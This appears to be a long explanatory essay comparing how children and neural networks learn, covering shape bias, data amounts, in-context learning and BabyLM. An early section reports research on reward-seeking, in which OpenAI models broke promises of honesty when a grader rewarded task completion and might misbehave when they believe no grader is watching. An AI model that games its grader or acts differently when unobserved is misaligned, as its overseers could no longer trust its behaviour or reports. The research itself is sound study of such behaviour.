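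Engineers can correct the problem if they notice it. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

### Models that try to please the grader

A language model could acquire a goal that is much harder to separate from the intended one. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automatic, scores the model's outputs. If the grader rewards good work, a model that tries to do good work and a model that tries to satisfy the grader will behave the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second tendency reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they looked for a way to distinguish it from trying to do good work.

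Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers completing the task. The researchers used documents because a model might treat the same claims in a prompt as false or as part of a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

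The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest when, according to the documents, honesty would earn a reward but its developers preferred dishonesty. It might have become more responsive to anything in the documents, so the researchers also compared other pairs of authorities on questions of programming style. The model increasingly followed the grader during training, but how often it followed users over developers changed comparatively little. A general increase in suggestibility is therefore an unlikely explanation.

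Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The size of the effect varied between tasks, and the o3 results come from a single training run, so these results do not show how strongly the models people use seek reward.

In CoinRun, engineers could fix the problem by moving the coin away from the right-hand end during training. The same approach may fail for reward-seeking, because engineers cannot easily create a training task in which satisfying the grader earns a low reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect that more varied training will not remove reward-seeking on its own.

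### Children and other people's rewards

Children exploit rewards too. The economist Joshua Gans has described offering his daughter sweets for helping her younger brother use the toilet. She then began giving the boy large amounts of water. She had learned what the reward depended on, as a model does when it makes a program's tests pass artificially.

At other times, children seem to care less about rewards than adults do. In 2022 Emily Liquin and Alison Gopnik published an experiment in which players could lose rewards by trying uncertain options. Adults tended to avoid an option after a loss, which stopped them from discovering when it was safe. Young children explored more despite the losses and were more likely to work out the rule.

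Rewarding an activity can also make it less attractive once the rewards stop. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett reported a study of nursery-school children who already liked drawing. Some drew to get a certificate they had been promised. A week or two later, with no certificate on offer, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the others did. A surprise certificate had no such effect, so the children's reason for drawing seems to have mattered more than the reward itself. In 1999 Edward Deci and colleagues combined the results of 128 experiments and found that expected, tangible rewards reduced later interest on average, although other psychologists dispute how widely this applies.

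Reinforcement learning changes a network's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and the change remains when the rewards stop. So a network rewarded for drawing does not later draw less, unlike the children with the certificates. But a reward-seeking model has a similar weakness, because its good behaviour depends on a belief that someone is grading it. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may no longer do what its developers intend when it believes that no grader is present.

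## Which features each learner relies on

A toy has a size, a shape, a colour and a surface pattern, and a new name for it could depend on any of these. Two learners given the same examples and names can therefore form different concepts. Children mostly go by shape, a tendency called the shape bias. Many image networks do not, and researchers disagree about what they rely on instead.

### The same categories for children and a network

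Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught six made-up categories, such as "modi" and "zorg", to 24 children aged five to seven. The members of a category shared a shape, a size or a surface pattern. For each category, the child saw six pairs of objects on a screen, each for six seconds. One, three or all six of the pairs came with a label, such as "These are both modis" or "Only this is a modi". For the rest, the experimenter said "Look at these!" The child then had to pick out the six members of the category from 12 new objects.

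The researchers also varied how easy the pairs were to compare, which they call alignment. In a well-aligned pair, a modi and another kind of object differed only in the feature that mattered, such as size, while in a poorly aligned pair they also differed in other ways, such as shape and colour. Two modis shown together had different colours if the pairs were well aligned. They had the same colour if the pairs were poorly aligned, which made colour look relevant.

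The other learner was a small convolutional network. The researchers trained it with 20 random seeds, using the same kinds of pairs and the same number of labels. They combined the usual loss on the labels with contrastive learning, applied here to pairs of objects rather than to words and pictures. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Defining feature | Pairs | Children (1, 3 and 6 labels) | Network (1, 3 and 6 labels) |
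|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Well aligned | 1.00, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.53, 0.69, 0.80 |
| Shape | Poorly aligned | 0.79, 0.94, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.53, 0.60 |
| Pattern | Well aligned | 1.00, 0.94, 1.00 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.90 |
| Pattern | Poorly aligned | 0.81, 0.73, 0.82 | 0.72, 0.98, 0.93 |
| Size | Well aligned | 0.69, 0.88, 1.00 | 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 |
| Size | Poorly aligned | 0.56, 0.62, 0.48 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |

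With one label and well-aligned pairs, the children scored perfectly on shape, while the network did little better than guessing. With poorly aligned pairs, the children stayed near chance on size, while the network made no mistakes. Extra labels helped the network with pattern, and with shape if the pairs were well aligned. Extra labels raised the children's scores by three to five points on average, which could easily be random variation. They may have helped the children with size when the pairs were well aligned.

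A larger object covers more of the picture, so the network could probably tell size from a simple total of the area covered. Its simplicity bias would favour such a feature. The children had a reason to disregard size, because English usually expresses it with an adjective such as "big" and the experimenter used a noun. Qiu and Leong suggest repeating the experiment with adjectives.

The children and the network learned under different conditions. The network's training included a signal for whether each unlabelled pair matched, which the children did not get. It also made 200 passes through the training data, whereas the children saw each pair once. But the children had five to seven years of experience with objects and names, and the network had none. Their scores also measure slightly different things. The children's score is the share of the six modis they picked, so picking too many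 objects would not lower it. The network's score counts its answers on both modis and other objects. Only about eight children contributed to each figure in the table.

The experiment therefore cannot show which learner is better. But extra passes and information should help the network with every feature, so they do not explain why it found size easy and shape hard while the children found the reverse. The children's earlier experience is a more likely explanation, if the shape bias comes from experience.

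### Whether children learn the shape bias

The psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones demonstrated the shape bias in 1988. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes how a three-year-old saw a small, blue, U-shaped wooden toy and heard "This is a dax." The researchers then showed the child other toys and asked whether each was a dax. Children accepted U-shaped toys of other sizes and materials but not toys of other shapes, and adults did the same in later experiments. Yee, Jones and Smith (2012), in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, point out that the standard task uses simple toys and exact matches, so a child has to know that shape matters but does not have to analyse how the parts of a complicated object fit together.

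One explanation is that children learn the bias from the names they already know. Most of the objects that toddlers learn to name belong to categories with a typical shape, such as balls and cups. A child who has learned enough of these names could conclude that objects with the same name generally have similar shapes.

Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, trained eight 17-month-olds, an age at which children do not yet consistently apply an object's name to others of the same shape. The children came in once a week for seven weeks and played with four pairs of objects. The two objects in a pair had the same name and shape but differed in everything else. In the ninth week, the children heard new names for objects they had never seen, and chose which of three others had the same name. They picked the one with the same shape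 70% of the time, compared with 34% for eight untrained children and 33% for guessing. Outside the laboratory, the trained children learned an average of 41 new object names in about eight weeks, compared with 14 for the untrained children. The two groups learned other kinds of words equally fast.

A second experiment separated the effect of names from the effect of shapes. Some children played with the same pairs but heard no names. Others heard the names, but for objects grouped by colour or texture. When tested on new names and objects, these two groups chose the object with the matching shape 32% and 34% of the time, compared with 65% for a group given the original training. The children who had heard no names had learned that shape mattered for the objects they played with, but did not apply this to new objects.

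Training can also produce a different bias. In *Beyond the Shape of Things*, Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021) spent seven weeks teaching twelve 17-month-olds to name objects by what they do. These infants then extended new names by function, while 12 others, who had handled the same objects without hearing names or seeing demonstrations, did not. Experience outside the laboratory may matter too, since adults and children in the United States rely on shape more than Tsimane' speakers in the Bolivian Amazon.

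These training groups were all small, and their results show that experience can create a shape bias, not that every child acquires it this way. Some infants have relied on shape earlier than this account predicts, regardless of how many words they knew. Children may also use shape as a clue to what kind of thing an object is, and stop using it when they have a better clue. Preschoolers often go by an object's function instead of its shape if the function explains why the object is built as it is.

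Knowing many object names does not lead every learner to rely on shape. A border collie called Gable, who could fetch 43 objects by name, extended the toy name "dax" to objects of similar size in all ten trials. After more than five weeks with the toy, he extended the name to objects of similar texture instead. Gable also got to know objects by carrying them in his mouth, which may make size and texture easier to notice than shape. A single dog is weak evidence about dogs in general.

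### A cat with an elephant's skin

Researchers usually test networks with photographs rather than toys. The best-known test comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, who made pictures in which shape and texture indicate different animals or objects. They used style transfer, a method that keeps the outlines of one picture and gives it the surface of another. A cat, for example, gets the grey, wrinkled skin of an elephant. These are called cue-conflict images, and the score is

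shape bias = answers matching the shape / (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture).

If a network classifies 20 such pictures as "cat", 60 as "elephant" and 20 as something else, its shape bias is 20/80, or 0.25, because the last 20 pictures do not count.

The researchers showed 1,280 of these pictures to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. People had a shape bias of 0.96, while the networks ranged from 0.17 to 0.43. The widely used ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.22.

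This is partly because a network can classify many ordinary photographs without learning whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could only combine evidence from separate squares of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an outline. The correct category was still among its top five answers for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When the researchers repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept the labels, this figure fell to 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 0.81. It identified only 60% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76% after ordinary training, but a network trained on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuned on the ordinary ones reached 77%.

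### Doubts about the texture claim

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) challenges both the cue-conflict test and the conclusion drawn from it. The "texture" in the test pictures often includes colours and small shapes, such as parts of clocks, and it fills the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

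Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into 9 or 36 squares and shuffled them, which breaks up shapes but leaves the texture inside each square intact. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping most edges. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs.

| Share of original accuracy kept | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
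|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy on images shuffled into 36 squares, which a network that relied mainly on texture should have handled well. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends on local shape, meaning the contours of small parts. However, shuffling also creates false edges between squares, which could confuse a network whether or not it relies on local shape. The basic network also lost much more accuracy than people did when texture was smoothed, so it did use texture, but less than local shape.

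Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the cue-conflict score also ignores how often a network identifies either cue correctly. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 0.8, the same as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture. Kim and colleagues instead used separate pictures for each cue, such as an hourglass for shape and a strawberry's surface for texture, and measured how highly a network ranked the correct answer among all its categories. By this measure, a ResNet-50's relative preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. Large pretrained models preferred shape.

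The test by Burgert and colleagues shows which information a network can use when it receives only one kind, but not which it follows when two kinds conflict, so it does not contradict the original observation that many networks call the cat an elephant. The claim that convolutional networks are texture-biased by nature is much less convincing, because the same ResNet-50 behaves differently when trained differently. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour.

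### New names for altered objects

Researchers can also give general-purpose models the dax test by putting the new name and object in the prompt. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave five vision-language models made-up names for 90 objects, some familiar and some invented. They then altered each object step by step, for example by changing its texture or removing its parts, and asked whether the name still applied. Thirty adults answered the same question for some of the pictures, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

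Adults and models were both most sensitive to added, missing or deformed parts, but the models kept the name for much longer. After ten rounds of deforming an object or removing parts, the adults' average rating was below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. Some of this difference may come from a tendency to agree among the models. One model, Qwen2-VL, gave two completely different objects a rating of 6 in 30% of cases. All five models are now at least a year old, so the results may not apply to current ones. But they show that a model can rank changes in the same order as people do and still have a much broader concept.

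### A visual diet that matures

Infants see blurred images with weak contrast and little colour, and their vision takes years to mature. Engineers normally train networks on sharp, colourful photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference affects which features a network learns. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade the training photographs, but kept the labels the same. Each pass through the photographs corresponded to one, two or four months of a person's life, so the photographs became less degraded as training went on.

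The first change is blur, whose width in pixels is

blur = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x),

where w is the width of the photograph in pixels and x is sharpness of vision, with 1 for normal adult vision. A person with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet from something that most people can make out from 600 feet. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, this gives a blur of about 9 pixels, compared with 0.3 for normal vision.

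To imitate weak contrast sensitivity, the program splits the photograph into wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. It then deletes every pattern weaker than

threshold = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1),

where P is the strength of the strongest pattern, t is the simulated age in months and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set how severe the loss is at first and how quickly it fades. With β = 0.0001, λ = 100 and C = 0 at birth, the program deletes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the greatest strength. If C has risen to 0.9 by 200 months, the threshold is 20 times lower.

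Colour fades in by mixing a grey copy of the photograph with the original:

picture = (1 − S) × grey copy + S × original,

where S rises from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 1.5 million photographs and measured shape bias with the cue-conflict pictures, without degrading them.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
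| Sharp photographs throughout | 0.34 | 63.0% |
| Diet set to favour accuracy | 0.70 | 65.0% |
| Balanced diet | 0.83 | 58.7% |

A third setting, which favoured shape over accuracy, reached a shape bias of 0.90, compared with about 0.96 for adults and about 0.88 for children aged four to six. Networks with a stronger shape bias were generally somewhat less accurate, but the mildest diet improved both shape bias and accuracy. The balanced diet also raised shape bias in eight other kinds of network.

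The order of the images in the diet made a difference, beyond the variety the diet added. The researchers tested this by training networks with the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order. After about the first 20 simulated months, these networks had a clearly lower shape bias than those that followed the natural order.

The loss of contrast mattered most, although earlier work had concentrated on blur. Blur alone raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.41, and blur with colour raised it to 0.44. Contrast alone raised it to 0.73, close to the 0.85 reached with the balanced diet. Each figure comes from one trained network, but the difference is large. Lu and colleagues explain that the strong, broad patterns in a photograph carry most of an object's outline, while the weak ones carry mainly texture. The contrast threshold removes weak patterns at every scale, whereas blur removes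 all fine detail, strong or weak.

Because cue-conflict scores are unreliable, the researchers also used pictures in which the outline of an object, such as a teapot, is hidden in the arrangement of a natural scene. The network with the strongest diet found 36% of the shapes, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network trained on repainted photographs found only 14%, despite scoring well on the cue-conflict test. Networks therefore seem to learn something about whole shapes from the diet that they do not learn from repainted photographs. People still do better, finding most such shapes easily.

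It is less clear whether poor early vision gives children their shape bias. Children born with cataracts that were later removed can have lasting difficulty recognising how the parts of an image are arranged, perhaps because they missed part of normal visual development. But cataracts block far more than an infant's usual blur does, and Lu and colleagues caution that their filters do not reproduce what infants see. The toddlers in Smith's experiments presumably all had normal early vision, yet only those who learned names for things of the same shape extended new names by shape.

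Sight and naming could both contribute to a child's use of shape. Early vision may make whole shapes easier to recognise, and names may then teach the child when to use them. The evidence that features depend on the history of the input as well as the labels is more direct for networks, because Lu and colleagues changed only the photographs and their order. Qiu and Leong's network had no such history, so its trouble with shape may come more from starting with random weights than from a limitation of neural networks in general.

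## Prior knowledge: evolution, early experience and pretraining

A learner that already knows something relevant needs fewer examples. Suppose a new word could have any of 1,024 equally likely meanings, and the learner can point at one object at a time and hear whether it has that name. Each answer rules out at best half of the remaining meanings, so the learner needs at least ten answers to be sure. If earlier experience has already cut the list to eight meanings, three answers may be enough. The experienced learner would look three times as fast if we only counted examples, even if both learners reason in the same way.

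Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all learning methods generalise equally well when averaged over every possible pattern. A method does better only if its inductive bias suits the patterns it meets. Ilievski and colleagues think people can learn from a few examples largely because people already know, from evolution, experience or both, how objects and other people behave.

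### How much each learner receives

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) compares the amounts of language each receives and estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on their surroundings. Keen readers can add about 10 million words a year by reading. The last two rows of the table update the comparison with the figure that Treger and Ullman (2025) give for Meta's Llama in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* and DeepSeek's own figure for its 2026 model.

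| Learner | Language received |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million words |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million words |
| Twenty-year-old who also reads a lot | 400 million words |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion tokens |
| Llama | 15 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 45 trillion tokens |

Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000 to 100,000). At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, DeepSeek's model received about 84,000 times as much language as the well-read adult and more than five million times as much as the child who hears little. The gap is now closer to five to seven orders of magnitude, although some of the model's tokens represent images.

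Frank offers three explanations, and all three could be true. Children may be born with some knowledge of objects and people, or with brains that acquire it quickly. They also see, touch and smell the things words refer to. And much of what they hear comes from conversations in which they take part, with adults who simplify their speech.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that the gap runs the other way if we count everything a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, the child has received

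16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

through the eyes alone. DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens come to less than 0.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes at four bytes each. However, the result depends heavily on the assumed rate. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, which would reduce the child's total to about 0.14 × 10¹⁵ bytes, slightly less than the model's.

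Bytes are also a poor measure of what a learner can use. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives millions of bytes and learns almost nothing, while a 50-byte sentence can convey a fact that took someone years to discover. Children born blind also learn to talk, often with only a slight delay, so the volume of visual input cannot be the main reason children need so few words. It may still help explain what sighted children know about space and objects.

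### Rules for a fair comparison

Frank adds that some of the gap may come from the tests, because researchers give models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help. To deal with this, Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the distinction in linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float. They evidently expect objects to fall and just have poor control of their hands.

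Firestone proposes three rules for separating the two in comparisons with machines.

One approach is to give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a network call it a dog, though people see no difference. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes needed to fool them became large enough that people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.

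Another approach is to put people under the same limits as the machine. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", but they have to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from labels on the same list agreed with the networks more often than chance.

Researchers can also adapt the task to each learner. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a certain point. Networks' accuracy also drops sharply when the patches are selected for them. It had seemed to decline gradually only because people had chosen the patches.

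Comparisons that follow these rules can also confirm a difference between people and networks. Nine image networks did little better than guessing when they had to decide whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Neither eyesight nor a restricted list of answers could explain this gap. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* points out that comparisons can also be unfair because critics often score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

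Comparing the word counts of models and children breaks Firestone's rules, because a model's text covers far more subjects and languages than a five-year-old has to learn. A fairer comparison would train a network on as many words as a child hears and test it only on what a child might know.

### Is evolution a kind of pretraining?

People also inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which some researchers compare to pretraining. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed the comparison with Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). He sees some resemblance and thinks pretraining is meant to serve the purpose of both evolution and childhood, but he stresses how much the amounts of data differ.

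The size of the genome limits how far the comparison can go. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so each letter holds two bits:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes.

A language model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, about 270 times as much as the human genome. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one bit for each would take the capacity of more than 16,000 genomes. DNA therefore cannot contain a list of connection strengths the way a file contains a model's weights.

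The human genome can contain rules for growing a brain, such as which kinds of cell connect, how experience changes the connections, what feels rewarding and what a newborn looks at. These rules are more like the program an engineer writes before training than the weights that training produces. Such a program can be short and still have a large effect. The code for training a language model takes up far less space than the genome's 750 megabytes, and a foal's genome is enough to get the foal walking within hours of birth.

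Sutskever concludes that evolution can explain why people see and move so well, because their ancestors needed those abilities for millions of years. He finds this much less plausible for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. He argues that if people also learn those quickly, they probably have a better general method of learning rather than a store of inherited knowledge. But people may learn mathematics with older abilities, such as judging quantities and following the steps of a plan. A better method of learning would also be inherited from evolution, and the genome has room to encode it as a short set of rules.

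### Learning from the prompt

Pretraining also gives a network prior knowledge. An engineer who starts from a large pretrained vision network, instead of random weights, may need only a handful of labelled images to train it to recognise tapirs.

Large language models can go further and learn from examples without any change to their weights, which is in-context learning. Suppose a user types

tapir = blue, cow = blue, shark = red, whale =

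and the model has to continue. "Red" is right if the colours separate land animals from sea animals, and "blue" is right if they separate mammals from fish. Three examples cannot settle this, and the colours carry no information of their own. Whichever answer the model gives, it draws on what pretraining taught it about animals. If the user adds "dolphin = blue", a good model will switch to "blue" for the whale, then forget the rule when the conversation ends.

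Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same information in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They mainly tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using made-up facts so that the answers could not have appeared in its pretraining data. One set of 3,600 examples described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description and asked the model to pick the right name from four.

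The fine-tuned model got almost none of these right. With the whole set in its prompt, the model was right nearly every time. The loss function helps to explain the failure, because fine-tuning reduced

−ln p(description | name),

whereas the question depends on p(name | description). A person who learns one usually gets the other almost free. In the network, raising one probability does not automatically raise the other. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had appeared as the correct continuation in training, whatever the description was.

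Putting the facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues built a larger body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, using nonsense words for everything. For instance, a learner could work out from "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" that gruds are rony. The fine-tuned model did better than chance even on reversed facts, probably because it could also infer the answer from related facts. In-context learning was still moderately better overall. Neither method did well when the model had learned only one fact about a category.

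Fine-tuning improved greatly when the researchers first had a model read the material in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, then added these to the training examples. In many cases it then did better than in-context learning. The model therefore had access to the knowledge needed for the reversals, but ordinary fine-tuning did not use it. A model can use what it learns from a prompt flexibly, but only while the prompt is present, whereas what it learns permanently through training is less flexible. People do not have this division to the same degree.

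### Practice at learning

Engineers can also train a network to learn from examples in its prompt. In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack systematicity, the ability to recombine known parts. Anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog", but nothing about a neural network seemed to guarantee that if it could process one sentence, it could process the other.

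In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard network using a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. Each task uses a small invented language. If "dax" means a red dot, "wif" means a green dot and "dax fep" means three red dots, then "wif fep" should mean three green dots. The words change meaning from one task to the next, so the network can reduce its loss only by working out the meanings from each task's examples, not by memorising them. After this training, it handled new combinations about as systematically as people did.

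*Compositional-ARC* (2025) extended the method from invented languages to abstract puzzles about shapes. Others doubt that the method answers Fodor and Pylyshyn. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) describes several combinations on which the trained network still fails. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) objects to the name "meta-learning" because the many small tasks amount to one large training task, after which the network's weights stay fixed. On this view, the method is a kind of pretraining.

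That objection seems right, but it makes the result more relevant to ordinary language models. The result suggests that a network can learn a systematic way of combining words from the right pretraining, without special machinery. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where training on a wide range of tasks gives a network something like a Bayesian prior over the tasks it may meet next. A child who has already learned a thousand words has had similar practice. However, Lake and Baroni's network needed a very large number of tasks, all of the same narrow kind, to learn to combine words systematically.

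### Language from a child's ration of words

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, follows Firestone's advice to give machines human limits. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a category for smaller datasets. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models. The organisers also capped training at one billion words, counting repeats, because few children hear the same sentence dozens of times.

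The models learned a good deal of grammar. In one test, a model should give a grammatical sentence such as "The tapirs are asleep" a higher probability than an ungrammatical one such as "The tapirs is asleep". Some of the small models did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They fell short of Llama and people on broader tests of language understanding, and on a test of everyday knowledge they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

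They also had too little data to develop reliable in-context learning. Earlier work had found that the mechanisms for it appear only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A five-year-old who has heard at most 60 million words can learn the rules of a new board game from a short explanation. This is one of the clearest differences between how people and neural networks learn.

Attempts to imitate childhood more closely have not helped much so far. Many entrants arranged the training text from easy to hard, but the best models came from changes to the network's design or training objective. A new category let models learn from the feedback of a larger "teacher" model, but this worked less well than training on ordinary text. The only entry in the category for text with images did worse than the organisers' own models.

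In February, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the fourth challenge adds Dutch and Chinese. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) confirms that the word limits are unchanged. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best score for English grammar in the multilingual category was 80.75% in May. It also describes a French model that scored 85.97% on a similar test of Quebec French. The tests differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but both suggest that a network can learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

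The training data only roughly resembles what a child hears. Of the 100 million words that the organisers supplied in 2025, 29 million were speech to children, and most of the rest came from stories, film subtitles and a simplified Wikipedia. A child also hears words in places such as a kitchen or a park, where many of them refer to things around the child.

### Teaching concepts in an infant's order

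Infants learn some concepts before others, and the early ones may make the later ones easier to learn. In a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants saw a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. When the toys swapped places, the infants expected the hand to reach for the same toy in its new place. They had no such expectation when a rod replaced the hand, so infants seem to treat people, but not objects, as having goals.

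Treger and Ullman used simple icons to build a version for networks. A girl who had gone to a cake would follow the cake to its new place, while a suitcase would return to its old position. They compared a network that also received the label "animate" or "inanimate" with one that had to discover the distinction. With 320 training examples, the network with labels made no mistakes on new objects, while the other was about 80% accurate. With four times as many examples, the network without labels improved only to 87%.

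This comparison is not quite fair, since one network had extra information. In a later experiment, both networks received two additional pictures that showed whether the actor could move by itself, a cue that infants use. One network first learned to recognise animate actors from these pictures, then used the answer to predict movement. The other learned to predict movement directly from all seven pictures. The staged network again became nearly perfect, while the direct one reached about 60%, then 74% with twice the data and 85% with the largest set.

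The researchers still had to specify animacy as the concept for the staged network to learn, and in their pictures it determined every movement. An infant has to find such concepts without being told, among people who sometimes change their minds. The result therefore supports breaking a problem into useful steps more than copying the order in which children develop. It is compatible with BabyLM, where sorting text by difficulty added no new concept. The visual diet that raised shape bias also worked by changing what the network could see early on, not merely by putting easier pictures first.

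Treger and Ullman then tested 200 adults and eight general-purpose models on videos of the same kind. The models had no special training. The figures are percentages of correct predictions, and guessing would score 50.

| | Animate actor | Inanimate actor |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 |
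| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 |

The newer models generally did better, and Qwen 3.5 Plus did at least as well as adults in both conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have predicted that nearly everything, including people, would return to its old position. A quarter of the adults also gave the "wrong" answer for animate actors, so the test measures agreement with a common expectation rather than knowledge of a fact. The results still show that end-to-end training can produce the distinction between people and things, although several capable models did not make it here.

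### Models and schoolchildren on the same tasks

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 22 vision-language models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks covered vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, reasoning about other people's beliefs and feelings, completing visual patterns, and mental rotation, which means deciding which of two shapes is a turned version of a third and which is its mirror image.

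Larger models were more accurate. They did well on language and mathematics, and two of the commercial models got every mathematics question in the analysis right. The models did poorly on the visual patterns, and all of them were close to chance on mental rotation. Models and children also had difficulty with different questions. Children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. Solid shapes were easier than flat ones for models to rotate, but harder for children.

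The researchers also compared the models' mistakes with children's, by measuring how far each model's distribution of answers differed from that of children at a given level of ability. In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people, small models made mistakes like those of less able children, and large models resembled more able ones. This did not hold for vocabulary or visual patterns. Models may therefore pass through something like a child's stages in some skills but not others.

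Firestone's distinction matters for the failures because the researchers shrank the pictures to 512 by 512 pixels and limited the length of the commercial models' responses, either of which could have hidden some ability. Networks built specifically for mental rotation can solve it, so not all neural networks have this weakness. Tan and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the vision component of current models. These models have been trained on far more language than any child encounters, but on much less of every other kind of experience.

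### Do models generalise worse than people?

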